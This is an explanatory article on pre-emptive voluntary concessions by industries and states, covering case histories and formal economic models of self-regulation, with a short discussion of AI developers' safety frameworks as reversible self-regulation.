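# Pre-emptive voluntary concessions on safety rules by AI developers and states

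## What a pre-emptive concession is and how to recognise one

Herbert Phillips, technical director of the US Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, explained why an industry might restrain itself before the law required it to. In a remark published by 1975, he said that an industry as conspicuous as his faced the threat of regulation all the time, and that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". In *Preempting future regulations*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) open a chapter on this strategy with his words and a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 1995 about derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Six of Wall Street's largest securities firms had agreed to tighten their controls on the most disputed parts of that business, hoping to head off legal restrictions on privately traded derivatives.

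Both are examples of a pre-emptive concession: a limit that an actor accepts, before a binding rule exists, to make a stricter rule less likely. The actor can be a company, an industry or a state. Its core interest is whatever the concession serves to protect. For the securities firms, that was presumably the private derivatives trade. For an AI developer, it might be the freedom to train and release new models, and for a state, the right to keep a class of weapons. The regulatory threat is the actor's estimate of the chance that a stricter binding rule will come if it does nothing. Because that estimate can be wrong, a company can make a real concession to prevent a law that was never going to pass.

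In the economic model in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a partial offer can be enough to head off stricter rules. Political action takes resources from the public too, so people who already have part of what they want may not fight for the rest.

### Five questions to ask of any offer

The definition is awkward to apply because the words "so that" make purpose part of it, and nobody can observe a purpose. The circumstances of an offer are easier to establish, and five questions cover most of the ones that matter.

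1. Did the offer come before organised pressure or a pending rule?
2. Did it cost anything the actor was not already paying? Lost sales and delays count as well as money spent.
3. Which core interest did it protect? If nobody can name one, it is hard to see what the concession was supposed to buy.
4. Was a stricter rule plausible? A regulator with the power to act, or a bill with votes behind it, makes it so.
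5. Can the actor take the offer back? A company can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon, whereas withdrawal from a treaty takes longer and more people notice.

JUUL, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, restricted shop sales of the sweet and fruity flavours that appeal to children and teenagers. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, thought the company was trying to prevent something harsher, such as a ban on all shop sales or on every flavoured product, including mint and menthol. On that reading, the core interest was the shop trade and the remaining flavours. A stricter rule was at least conceivable, and the company gave up some sales, though it is unclear how many it would have lost anyway. It could also reverse its own sales policy. But this is Malhotra's reading, not the company's, and it is harder to tell whether the restriction came early enough to be pre-emptive,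 since a product known for attracting teenagers will usually have drawn complaints already.

The earlier an offer comes, the weaker the threat behind it usually is. If nobody is pressing for a rule, the actor has little reason to concede anything. If a bill is a week from passing, the threat is plain but the offer is hardly early. Most offers come somewhere in between, as pressure grows from stray complaints to press coverage and campaigns, and then to hearings, a draft bill and a date for the vote. Phillips described a threat that never went away, and under a threat like that no moment is clearly "before". Campaigners may also apply pressure to create the threat. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), activists start and prolong boycotts to make public regulation more likely, while the company restrains itself to keep regulation away. "Before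 public pressure" is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to record how far the pressure had grown when the offer came than to answer yes or no.

A single programme can also become more like a pre-emptive concession over time. In 1995 the Federation of German Industries promised voluntary cuts in fuel consumption of up to 20 per cent below 1987 levels by 2005. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, a digest of case studies from Resources, reports that no threat of regulation accompanied the original promise. The goals became stricter later, when the government applied pressure and industry wanted to avoid mandatory requirements. Only this later tightening clearly fits the definition of a pre-emptive concession.

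A limit that an actor can withdraw once attention moves on is worth very little to the public. But a concession can be hard to retreat from in practice, because campaigners may treat it as the starting point for their next demand. The economist Thomas Lyon raised this possibility in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*. He wrote that activists keep the political resources they have saved and may hope to build stronger controls on top of what industry has already done.

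### Four things that look like a concession

A concession made after a scandal can still be pre-emptive if it comes before a law. A toymaker that changes its paint the week after newspapers report poisoned children is reacting to a scandal. The harm is already public, and the new limit serves mainly to repair the company's standing or to meet an existing demand. Real cases are less clear-cut. After a release of toxic chemicals from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey by the American chemical industry's trade association found that the public trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms. The association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of health, safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. The programme was plainly a reaction to the disaster, but Lyon counts forestalling government intervention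 among its main aims, and a past president of the association came close to naming the core interest outright by calling it "the industry's franchise to operate".

Whereas a pre-emptive concession is meant to make a law less likely, regulation-seeking means asking for a binding rule that would help the actor, for instance by costing rivals more. A brewery that already owns an expensive water filter might ask parliament to make every brewery install one. The two can be confused because a voluntary limit can be part of the request. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and margins were low. After new evidence of the damage emerged in March 1988, the company volunteered to stop production entirely by 1999. By June 1990 governments had amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on these chemicals, to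 require a complete phase-out by 2000. In Lyon's account, DuPont's promise made the stricter treaty more likely by showing regulators that the change was affordable, and the company gained most from it because it held a substantial lead in substitutes.

A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and the rule can still be a good one. Lyon, for example, thought the environmental benefit of the phase-out probably outweighed any loss of competition. Seeking a rule is therefore different from regulatory capture, which means shaping rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

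The easiest way to imitate a concession is to promise something the actor would have done anyway. For example, an airline that has already ordered quieter aircraft to save fuel might pledge to reduce its noise by the year they arrive. It has conceded nothing, although its press release may look just like one that announces a sacrifice. To detect this, an observer needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the promise. The German declaration shows why the baseline matters. Industry had met most of its commitments by 2000, five years early. But for cement, the one industry with enough historical data for a comparison, Resources reports that annual gains in fuel efficiency under the pledge were about the same as the average of the previous two decades. An empty promise may still delay a law if officials believe it, so the delay doesn't show that the actor gave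 anything up.

Voluntary limits can also come from sincere caution. The owner of a small laboratory might shut down an experiment she thinks is unsafe, though nobody has complained and she expects no law on the subject. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* explains such conduct without any regulatory threat, deriving it from altruistic preferences, with organisations such as certification bodies to reduce free-riding. *Strategic and moral motivation for corporate social responsibility*, a study of 111 Dutch firms, found that firms were more deeply involved in social responsibility where management saw it as a moral duty than where management saw it as a route to long-run profit. This is weak evidence about any particular offer, because managers may prefer to describe themselves as dutiful and the result was clearest for employee relations, which are quite different from limits offered under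 the threat of a law.

### Why conduct rarely gives away the motive

These actors might all announce the same limit for different reasons. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, list several reasons a firm might voluntarily cut pollution: to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, to bring about tighter standards that hurt rivals, to avoid future liability, to ward off a boycott, or to be inspected less often. Firms with the first two motives want opposite things from the legislature, even though they make the same cut.

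MacDonald (2019), in *Corporate Moral Motivation*, doubts that even people inside a company can always know its motive. He imagines a greeting-card company whose people all support a switch to recycled paper but give reporters seven different, honest reasons. The chief executive is thinking of his or her legacy, the vice-president for regulatory affairs wants to get ahead of regulation, the head of communications sees a good press release, and one employee simply thinks it is right. MacDonald concludes that in a case like this the company may have no motive to discover. He accepts that the motive is clear in other cases. If everyone at a drug company thinks its sales practices are acceptable, and the company changes them only because going to court is risky, then its motive is to avoid prosecution.

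It is usually a mistake to say confidently that a single decision was a "concession" or "caution", and mixed motives are probably normal. Statements from the time of the decision are useful evidence, especially those not written for the public. A pattern across many decisions also helps. If companies restrain themselves more when a law looks more likely, at least some of them are probably responding to the threat, even if nobody can tell which.

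An actor's motive for adopting a limit may not change its immediate effect, since a limit adopted out of conscience can persuade legislators that no law is needed just as well as a calculated one. But the motive helps predict whether the limit will last. When the threat of a law fades, an actor who conceded only to avoid it loses the reason to keep the limit, while a sincerely cautious actor does not. Whether an actor keeps the limit after the threat fades is therefore one of the few tests of motive based on conduct. It is an imperfect test, because a sincere actor may also abandon a limit that becomes expensive.

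### Self-regulation, voluntary agreements and federal preemption

Terms in this field are used loosely, partly because officials, trade associations and companies invented the schemes before anyone had analysed them systematically, as the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* observes. Two terms are enough for most purposes. Self-regulation means limits that a company or industry sets for itself and enforces, if at all, by itself. Responsible Care is an example. A voluntary agreement is one that a government has negotiated or invited but that has no legal force, such as the White House document of 29 September 2026 on AI (the Accord). The distinction is not sharp, since nearly all such schemes involve some discussion between government and business. Some agreements are barely voluntary. Denmark, for example, refunded almost all of the green taxes paid by energy-intensive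 firms if they signed an energy-efficiency agreement, and made them repay the refund if they failed to follow through.

Industry self-regulation and government voluntary programmes can both serve as pre-emptive concessions, but they tend to arise under different political conditions. Lyon observed that self-regulation usually appears under a strong regulatory threat, whereas American government programmes that invite voluntary action tend to appear when there is none, because political resistance has already defeated anything stronger. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993, abandoned them by June, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programmes instead, when companies had little regulation left to pre-empt. The prospect of a negotiation can also change what a company does beforehand. In the formal model in *Self-Regulation, Negotiated Agreements and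 Social Welfare* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2012), the outcome depends on who moves first and how much bargaining power each side has.

Free-riding is a further difficulty when a whole industry restrains itself. A company free-rides when other companies' restraint prevents a law and it benefits without restraining itself. Every company would rather free-ride, and if enough of them do, the industry will have no restraint to show lawmakers.

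Pre-emption, with a hyphen, here means the strategy of heading off a law by acting first. Federal preemption is a doctrine of American law by which national law displaces state law. In Phillips's own industry, for example, federal efficiency standards for appliances prevent states from adopting stricter ones. Chase, McHugh and Eilert (2012) object to this in *Federal Appliance Standards Should be the Floor, Not the Ceiling*. The doctrine can block lawsuits as well as state statutes. Sharkey, in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, cites *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that the state "requirements" displaced by a federal statute on cigarette labels could include private claims for damages. A single negotiation can involve both the strategy and the doctrine. A company that asks for a mild national law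 because it would displace stricter state laws is seeking regulation, even if it also offers some voluntary restraint.

### Frontier AI developers and the evidence

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out tasks across many subjects. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or delaying a release. Where no law requires a framework, it is a very pure form of self-regulation, because the developer writes it, applies it and can rewrite it. The burden on the developer is hard to judge in advance, because much of it arises only if a test finds a dangerous capability.

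Several kinds of evidence can help establish whether such policies are pre-emptive concessions, but none is sufficient alone. Formal models can show that the strategy is coherent and when it should succeed or backfire, but not that anyone follows it. Experiments can test whether an offer reduces the demand for a law, which the rest of the strategy depends on. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with voters, activists and government officials, though people answering a survey may respond differently from legislators in the middle of a political fight. Statistical studies can compare restraint under stronger and weaker threats of regulation, or the conduct of companies inside and outside a programme, if researchers can account for companies choosing whether to join.

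Case histories of industries and states show the order of events and occasionally the private reasoning, but they have a bias that is hard to remove. Failed pre-emption is easier to identify than successful pre-emption, because failure ends in a law, while the absence of a law may have other causes. The record of the AI developers has precise dates, which makes the question about timing easier to answer than it is for most industries, but it is short, and much of it consists of what the companies chose to publish.

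## Formal models: when early restraint stops a law

In Maxwell and colleagues' model of pre-emption, a partial offer can prevent a law because getting one passed takes money and effort. The people who want the law have to find out how a product harms them, work out which rule would help, find others who agree and then lobby for it.

### Three moves

The model concerns pollution, although the reasoning applies to any limit that the public wants and an industry finds costly. It has three stages:

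1. The companies choose how far to cut their pollution. They may choose not to cut it at all, but any cut they make is binding.
2. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to pay the fixed cost of organising. If they don't, no law follows. If they do, both sides spend money on influencing the government, and this contest settles how much further the companies must cut. Spending by citizens makes the law stricter and spending by companies makes it weaker, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
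3. The companies produce and sell their goods under whatever limits now apply.

The citizens are also the industry's customers, so they care about prices as well as pollution and do not want pollution cut without limit. Companies in the model can organise at no cost, which is a simplification, but there are few of them, and a company can work out what a rule would cost it much more easily than a citizen can work out what cleaner air is worth.

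Economists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last stage. The companies know how each level of pollution control would affect their profits, so they can predict how hard they would fight a law and how hard the citizens would fight for it. At the first stage, they look for the smallest cut in pollution that would keep the citizens out of politics. Then they compare the cost of that cut with the cost of doing nothing and facing a fight over the law.

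An early cut changes that contest for both sides. The citizens already have some of what they wanted, so further cuts are worth less to them and they spend less on lobbying. The companies have already made the cheap cuts, so further ones cost more and they resist harder. In the main case that Maxwell and colleagues study, an early cut leaves citizens better off even if they fight, despite the companies' tougher resistance. They don't fight because the early cut benefits them even more if they don't.

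Voluntary pollution cuts deter citizens from campaigning for a law by making them better off if they do nothing, which is an unusual form of deterrence. A shop that wants to keep a rival out of town normally tries to make opening there look unprofitable, for instance by preparing for a price war, and the rival earns the same from staying away whatever the shop does. Citizens enjoy cleaner air whether or not they campaigned for it, so each further cut reduces what they would gain from a campaign, until campaigning is no longer worthwhile. Lyon, writing in Regulation, described this kind of restraint as a real change that shifts the point from which interest groups start to compete.

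### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a law would require a cut of 10 units. Each unit is worth 10 to citizens, and organising costs them 40. A cut of *v* units costs the industry *v*². For simplicity, the law is certain to pass if citizens organise, it always brings the total cut to 10, and nobody spends anything on lobbying beyond the 40.

If the industry does nothing, citizens organise. They gain 100 from the law and pay 40 to organise, which leaves them with 60, while the industry pays 100. If the industry has already cut *v* units, the law would add only the remaining 10 − *v*, so citizens organise if 10(10 − *v*) is more than 40. At *v* = 6, the gain from the law equals the cost of organising, so citizens have nothing to gain by organising. (The industry can cut slightly more to break the tie.) The industry then pays 36 instead of 100, and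 citizens get 60, the same as they would have netted by organising.

A smaller cut does not prevent the law. If the industry cuts 3 units, citizens can still gain 70 by spending 40, so they organise and the law passes. The industry ends up cutting 10 units at a cost of 100, and the 9 it spent early has saved it nothing. If the bill had failed in the legislature, that 9 would have been a pure loss. In this model, a company that wants only to avoid a law should therefore offer enough to stop the campaign or offer nothing. Smaller concessions must have some other explanation. The company might have miscalculated, for example, or might hope that citizens will mistake a cut of 3 units for a cut of 6.

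The size of the offer depends heavily on how hard it is for citizens to organise:

| Cost of organising | Smallest cut that deters citizens | Cost of that cut to the industry | Value to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 6 | 36 | 60 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When organising is free, citizens will fight for any further cut, even a fraction of a unit. Only a voluntary cut as large as the one the law would require would stop them, so the industry gains nothing by moving early. When organising costs 100, the whole law is not worth fighting for, and the industry can safely do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues call such citizens "blockaded". Between these two costs, the voluntary cut shrinks steadily as organising gets harder, and it never gives citizens more than they would gain by campaigning.

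An industry may therefore offer nothing either because it sees no threat or because the threat is too strong for a concession to stop. Observers can't tell which without knowing something about the campaigners. In the full model, unlike the illustration, both sides also spend money on lobbying when they fight over a law, and avoiding that expense can make an early cut worthwhile even if organising is free.

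Maxwell and colleagues also used American data on toxic chemical releases to test their main prediction, that companies restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation grows. Their theoretical argument does not depend on the result.

### When the law might not pass

Campaigns often end in a bill that fails. Segerson's (2018) review of the field, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that many scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found a less straightforward relationship using a simplified version of the model in which an environmental group pays to enter politics and its bill then passes with some fixed probability.

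The illustration can show their finding if organising costs 10 instead of 40. Citizens compare this cost with the value of the remaining cut multiplied by the chance of getting it. The industry compares the certain cost of deterring them with the cost of the law multiplied by its chance of passing.

| Chance that the law passes | Cut needed to deter citizens | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of waiting | What the industry does |
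|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.3 | 11 | 15 | Concedes |
| 50% | 8 | 64 | 50 | Waits |
| 90% | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Concedes |

When the law is a long shot, a small offer is enough, because citizens would be paying for a campaign that will probably fail. When the law is nearly certain, the offer has to be large, but the industry would almost surely face something worse. In the middle, citizens are hopeful enough to demand a lot and the industry still has a fair chance of escaping altogether, so it takes that chance. The gap in the middle narrows as organising gets more expensive. With the original cost of 40 it disappears, and the industry concedes whenever the chance of a law is above 40 per cent. (Below that, citizens are blockaded.)

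Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue might go through all three conditions as a law becomes more likely over the years, with a burst of voluntary action, then a quiet period, then another burst. They propose this for further study and did not observe it. If they are right, a simple test that looks for more restraint wherever a law is more likely could miss real pre-emption.

The industry may also be unsure how easily its opponents can organise. Lyon and Maxwell let the opponents' cost of organising be low, medium or high, and calculated the industry's best offer for several sets of numbers, assuming the law would require a cut of 0.5 and had a 90 per cent chance of passing. When the cost averaged 0.17, greater uncertainty about it raised the best offer from 0.32 to 0.37, because offering a slightly larger cut was worthwhile to stop even a well-organised group. When the cost averaged 0.05,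 the same change lowered the offer from 0.45 to 0.39. Stopping a well-organised group would have taken a cut as large as the law's, so the industry offered enough to stop only a badly organised one and accepted the risk that a better-organised one would fight. A law can therefore follow a voluntary offer even when the industry made the best offer it could with what it knew.

### The welfare argument

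Maxwell and colleagues conclude that, under certain conditions, when an industry pre-empts a law, both the industry and the citizens do better than if the industry had made no early cut and the citizens had fought for a law. This can happen even though the industry pre-empts the law to get a weaker rule.

The industry does not lose from an early cut, because otherwise it would not make one. Citizens gain from the cut whether or not they then fight for a law. If they fight, the law demands less than it would have without the early cut, but that reduction is smaller than the early cut itself, so the total cut is larger. Citizens also spend less on lobbying, so they are better off than if they had fought an industry that had done nothing. If they choose not to fight, that must be at least as good for them as fighting after the early cut, so it is also better than fighting an industry that had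 done nothing.

In the worked illustration, citizens did no better than if they had campaigned against an industry that had made no early cuts, because the law would have brought the total cut to 10 whatever the industry had already done. If each unit cut early instead takes only 0.8 units off what the law would add, an early cut of 6 no longer prevents a campaign, since campaigning would bring the total to 11.2. The industry has to offer 7.5, at a cost of about 56, and citizens get 75 rather than the 60 they would have got by campaigning had the industry made no early cuts.

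This version also reproduces a counterintuitive conclusion of the paper, that helping citizens to campaign can hurt them. If organising costs 25, the industry deters citizens with a cut of about 9.4. The industry pays 88 and citizens get 94. If the government tries to help by lowering the cost of organising to 15, deterring citizens would cost the industry more than the law would, so it stops trying. Citizens then have to campaign for the law and end up with 85, and the industry pays 100. Maxwell and colleagues use this argument to question public funding for consumer advocates in American utility cases. But it holds only over a limited range of organising costs. If organising were free, citizens would get 100, more than the 94 they got from the industry's offer.

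The paper also concludes that competition authorities should let companies agree on voluntary cuts together. When companies decide separately, they are less able to pre-empt a law because each can free-ride on the others' cuts.

The model compares pre-emption with a law that citizens have to pay to obtain, which is a low standard. In the main illustration the law is also too strict, since the tenth unit costs the industry 19 and is worth only 10. The best cut for the two sides combined is 5. If the law required that, citizens facing an organising cost of 40 would settle for a cut of 1, which would give them 10 and cost the industry 1, for a combined gain of 9. A fight would produce a combined loss of 15, so pre-emption is still an improvement. However, if officials had passed the law without waiting for a campaign, the combined gain would have been 25.

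Maxwell and colleagues show that when citizens outnumber companies, the political contest produces less pollution control than would be best for society. Each citizen considers only their own benefit when deciding how much to spend on lobbying, and this problem is worse in a large group. Voluntary cuts may move total pollution control closer to the best level or further from it. The welfare result means only that both sides do better than they could have expected from the existing political process.

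It also depends on several assumptions. One is that spending by one side doesn't change the effectiveness of the other side's spending too much. Another is that all citizens are alike, so in the model the industry can't satisfy an organised group with a concession that does little for everyone else. In reality, the people who would run a campaign may not be the people most exposed to the harm.

The argument that citizens must have gained because they chose not to fight also assumes that they know what the restraint is worth. Suppose the industry makes a cut of 3, but citizens can't measure it and believe it is 6. They choose not to fight, expecting a benefit of 60, but get only 30, while the industry bears a cost of 9 instead of 100. Their choice doesn't show that they gained, because they didn't know what they were choosing. This is a serious weakness in the argument wherever only the company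 can see what it has done.

### If the industry can undo the cut

The other essential assumption is that the restraint lasts. Maxwell and colleagues write that a company could bind itself, for example, by building the cleaner process into its factory, selling an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it logs a forest, or advertising a promise so heavily that it becomes a permanent part of the company's image. They add in a note that a choice that does not bind the company has "no commitment value and thus no strategic effect".

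In the original illustration, suppose that the industry can reverse its cut of 6 and that citizens have only one chance to organise. Once that chance has passed, the industry can save 36 by reversing the cut. Citizens who foresee this treat the offer as worthless, so they organise and get 60, and the industry pays 100. If the industry could have committed to the cut, it would have paid only 36, so the freedom to reverse it costs the industry 64. Citizens who trust the offer end up with nothing, when they could have had 60.

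A reversible cut can still work if citizens can campaign again. If they can organise at any time for 40, the industry must keep its cut at 6 or more to avoid the law. But a second campaign may be harder, after the volunteers have dispersed and the newspapers have turned to other stories. Suppose it would cost 70. A cut of 3 is then enough to prevent it, so the industry can reduce its cut from 6 to 3 after the first campaign stands down, leaving citizens with 30. Citizens who foresee this will refuse the original offer and campaign while it still costs 40.

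If citizens are not sure that the cut will last, the industry has to offer a larger one. When they put the chance that it lasts at 75 per cent, they value a cut of 6 at 45 and prefer to fight. The industry would then have to offer 8, which costs it 64 if it keeps its word. At 60 per cent, it would have to offer the full 10.

An AI developer's safety framework is reversible in this sense, so the model implies that a framework alone should do little to discourage well-informed campaigners from seeking a law. It would do more if the developer stood to lose a lot by breaking it, or if the campaigners and legislators it was meant to satisfy could quickly resume their push for a law once the developer weakened it.

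### Bargaining in the shadow of a law

In the models so far, the industry makes an offer on its own and waits to see whether anyone will fight. Often, though, the industry and a regulator negotiate a voluntary agreement. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the standard model of these negotiations. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe it, the regulator bargains with one company, or with a representative of the industry, over how much pollution it will cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a law.

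The illustration now needs a law that would require a cut of 5, the best level for society, and a regulator that wants to maximise the benefit to citizens minus the cost to the industry. A cut of 5 is worth 50 to citizens and costs the industry 25, for a net benefit of 25. If talks fail, the law has a 64 per cent chance of passing.

The industry's expected cost without an agreement is 64 per cent of 25, which is 16. It will therefore accept any cut up to 4, because a cut of 4 costs 16. The regulator's expected net benefit without an agreement is also 16, so it will accept any cut of at least 2, because a cut of 2 is worth 20 and costs 4. Any agreed cut between 2 and 4 leaves neither side worse off than it would be without an agreement.

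Such a range exists because both sides prefer a guaranteed moderate cut to a gamble. The industry would otherwise risk having to make a large cut, which is disproportionately expensive, and the regulator would risk getting none. In a closely related working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) conclude that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is a single company. With several companies, free-riding can make one less likely.

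The probability of a law shifts the whole range of acceptable cuts. If it falls from 64 to 36 per cent, the range moves from 2–4 to 1–3. This agrees with Segerson and Miceli's finding that a stronger threat generally leads to a larger cut. Where the agreement falls within the range depends on bargaining power, meaning each side's ability to get the outcome it prefers. A strong regulator could get a cut of 3 when the chance of a law is 36 per cent, while a weak one might get only 2 when the chance is 64 per cent. One therefore cannot judge how good the agreement will be from the strength of the threat without also knowing which side has more bargaining power.

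Segerson and Miceli also found that an agreement can reach the best level for society if a law is likely enough, but it isn't guaranteed to. This could happen, for example, if an agreement gives the industry more flexibility than a law would. Suppose the same cut of 5 would cost the industry 25 under an agreement but 36 under rigid legal rules. If the law had a 70 per cent chance of passing, the industry would expect to pay just over 25 without an agreement, so it would be willing to make the full cut voluntarily. A strong regulator could insist on that, while a weak one might settle for a cut of little more than 1.

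These results take the threat as given and assume that the industry keeps to the agreement. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, relaxes the first assumption by letting the political process determine both the threatened limit and its chance of passing. Glachant (2004) examines agreements that are not legally binding, when the polluter can also lobby the legislature. He finds that they never reach the best level for society, though they sometimes do better than the law the legislature would have passed under lobbying.

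### Early restraint before a negotiation

Companies can restrain themselves first and then negotiate. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) modelled this combination in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* and found that the same early restraint can help or harm society, depending on what the regulator can do next.

In their model, the company can make an early cut. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement, and if the talks fail, it takes a bill to the legislature. Unlike in Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator can make the bill more likely to pass by putting more work into gathering evidence and answering objections. That work takes resources, and the regulator does less of it when there is less to gain. An early cut gives society part of the benefit in advance, so the regulator works less hard to secure the rest.

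The illustration now also assumes that preparing a bill that passes with probability *p* costs the regulator 25*p*². With no early cut, the law would bring a net benefit of 25, and the regulator's best choice is to work until the bill has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If the company has already cut 2 units, that cut has delivered a net benefit of 16, so the law would add only 9 and the regulator stops at 18 per cent. A cut of about 2 is close to the company's best choice when it faces only the prospect of a law.

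| What the regulator can do | Early cut | Expected cost to the company | Expected net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislate only | None | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Legislate only | 2 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Negotiate, from a strong position | None | 12.5 | 22.9 |
| Negotiate, from a strong position | 2 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Negotiate, from a weak position | None | 0.4 | 6.3 |

If the regulator can only legislate, the early cut is good for everyone. The bill is less likely to pass, but the regulator saves effort, and society keeps the early cut if the bill fails. If the regulator can negotiate from a strong position, the same cut is bad for society. The two sides would have reached an agreement anyway, and its terms depended on how much the company feared the law. The company cuts early to make the law less likely, which lowers the final agreement from about 3.5 units to about 2.8 and lets the company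 cut less in total.

Fleckinger and Glachant find that in a game with negotiation, companies restrain themselves early only if the regulator's bargaining power is above a certain level. A company facing a weaker regulator has no need to, because it can already get an agreement on its own terms. So where negotiation is possible, early restraint may be a sign that the company expects hard bargaining.

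Fleckinger and Glachant argue that whether to ban regulators from making voluntary agreements depends on bargaining power. In the table, society would get 16.8 under a ban because the company would make an early cut, compared with 6.3 without a ban if the regulator is weak and 20.1 if it is strong. The ban would have to bind the regulator in advance, since once talks are possible both sides prefer an agreement to the risk of legislation.

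These conclusions assume that the regulator can influence whether the law passes. If it can influence only how strict the law is, early restraint makes no difference to society. In that case, when the regulator can only legislate, the company offers just enough to make legislation not worth the effort, much as the industry in the first illustration left citizens with exactly 60. When an agreement is possible, the company makes no early cut. The main conclusions still hold if the company can lobby against the bill.

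The order of moves matters too. Fleckinger and Glachant contrast their result with an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which the regulator tries to legislate first and offers a voluntary agreement with a subsidy only if the law fails. In that model, early restraint is good for society. Fleckinger and Glachant think their order is more realistic for Europe and Japan, where the threat of a law usually drives agreements, but they allow that American programmes may carry implicit subsidies such as technical help. For AI, the distinction would matter most where developers already have their own safety frameworks when a government invites them to negotiate. Those frameworks may have reduced what the government can obtain if it is using the threat of a law to get an agreement, but they have little threat left to weaken if a law has already failed and nothing stronger is available.

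## Formal models: when early restraint fails or brings a law on

In the basic model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies deter a campaign for a law by restraining themselves enough to satisfy citizens. The companies all want the same thing and can make their restraint last. Other models drop one of these conditions. In some, nobody makes the concession that would have prevented the law. In others, a company restrains itself because it wants the law to pass.

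### When one company's restraint would be enough

An industry can fail to prevent a law even if every company in it would gain by preventing it. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models this with two firms, such as investment funds, that compete for one investor's money. The funds first decide at the same time how accurate their public reports will be. A regulator acting for the investor sees their choices and decides whether to require full disclosure, which costs money to introduce and enforce. The funds then publish their reports, and the investor decides where to put the money.

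The investor may need only one informative report. The investor chooses the first fund if its report is good and the second fund if that report is bad. A vague report from the second fund would not change this decision. One fund's openness can therefore improve the investor's returns enough that a law is not worth its cost, even though the other fund discloses almost nothing.

An invented example, calculated with Suijs and Wielhouwer's formulas, shows the difficulty. Each fund has a 40 per cent chance of success. Success triples the investor's money, failure loses all of it, and a safe alternative returns it unchanged. The managers care only about how much of the investor's money they expect to attract. A law stops being worthwhile once one fund's reports are right 80 per cent of the time.

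| Situation | First fund's expected share | Second fund's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a law, and neither fund discloses | 50% | 50% |
| Only the first fund discloses, which prevents the law | 44% | 56% |
| Both disclose equally, which prevents the law | 34% | 34% |
| The law requires full disclosure | 32% | 32% |

(In the last two rows, the investor chooses the safe alternative when both reports are bad.)

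Each fund would rather disclose alone than face the law, but would much rather the other disclosed alone. If each waits for the other, both face the law, which neither wants. Equal disclosure, which a trade association would probably propose, is unstable here because either fund can raise its share from 34 to 56 per cent by not disclosing, without bringing on the law.

Equal disclosure can prevent a law that would be expensive compared with the money invested, because modest openness is then enough. It also helps if managers dislike large swings in funding. As the law gets cheaper, only unequal disclosure can prevent it, and below a certain cost only full disclosure can. When an investment is more likely to succeed than fail, the more open fund expects to attract more money than its rival, so it would willingly disclose first. Free-riding is therefore mainly a problem in risky markets.

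Suijs and Wielhouwer mention a regulator that tried to set disclosure standards for Dutch property funds and wanted at least 75 per cent of them to take part. Some funds were more willing than others, and after five years there was still no satisfactory agreement. The funds may have had other reasons to refuse, but the model suggests that the regulator might have done as well by agreeing standards with a few large ones.

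This result depends on one company's disclosure being useful even to an investor who chooses its competitor. Information about AI risks might sometimes work the same way. If a developer publishes evidence that its model can help someone make a weapon, officials learn something about similar models from other companies. But if the developer withholds that model, a competitor can still release one like it, so one developer's restraint would leave most of the demand for a law in place.

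### Restraint that invites a law

Companies usually know more than officials about what a stricter rule would cost them. Denicolò's *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (2008) shows how a company can use this advantage to bring on a law that hurts its rival.

His model has an efficient company, a less efficient rival and a government that wants the best outcome for society. Both companies know whether a cleaner technology is cheap or expensive to use, but the government doesn't. The efficient company first decides whether to adopt the technology voluntarily. The companies then compete, the government decides whether to make the technology compulsory, and the companies compete again. The rival has no reason to adopt early because it would only lose from the rule.

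One of Denicolò's numerical examples is easier to follow if each company's profit is set at 100 when both use the dirty technology.

| | Efficient company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean technology is cheap and compulsory | 156 | 25 |
| Clean technology is expensive and compulsory | 127 | 14 |

The efficient company gains from the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive, because its rival's costs rise by more than its own. Either way, it would tell officials that the technology is cheap, so they learn nothing from the claim. Early adoption is more convincing because, in this example, it costs the company nothing if the technology is cheap, but if the technology is expensive, it cuts the company's profit from 100 to 56 while the rival carries on as before.

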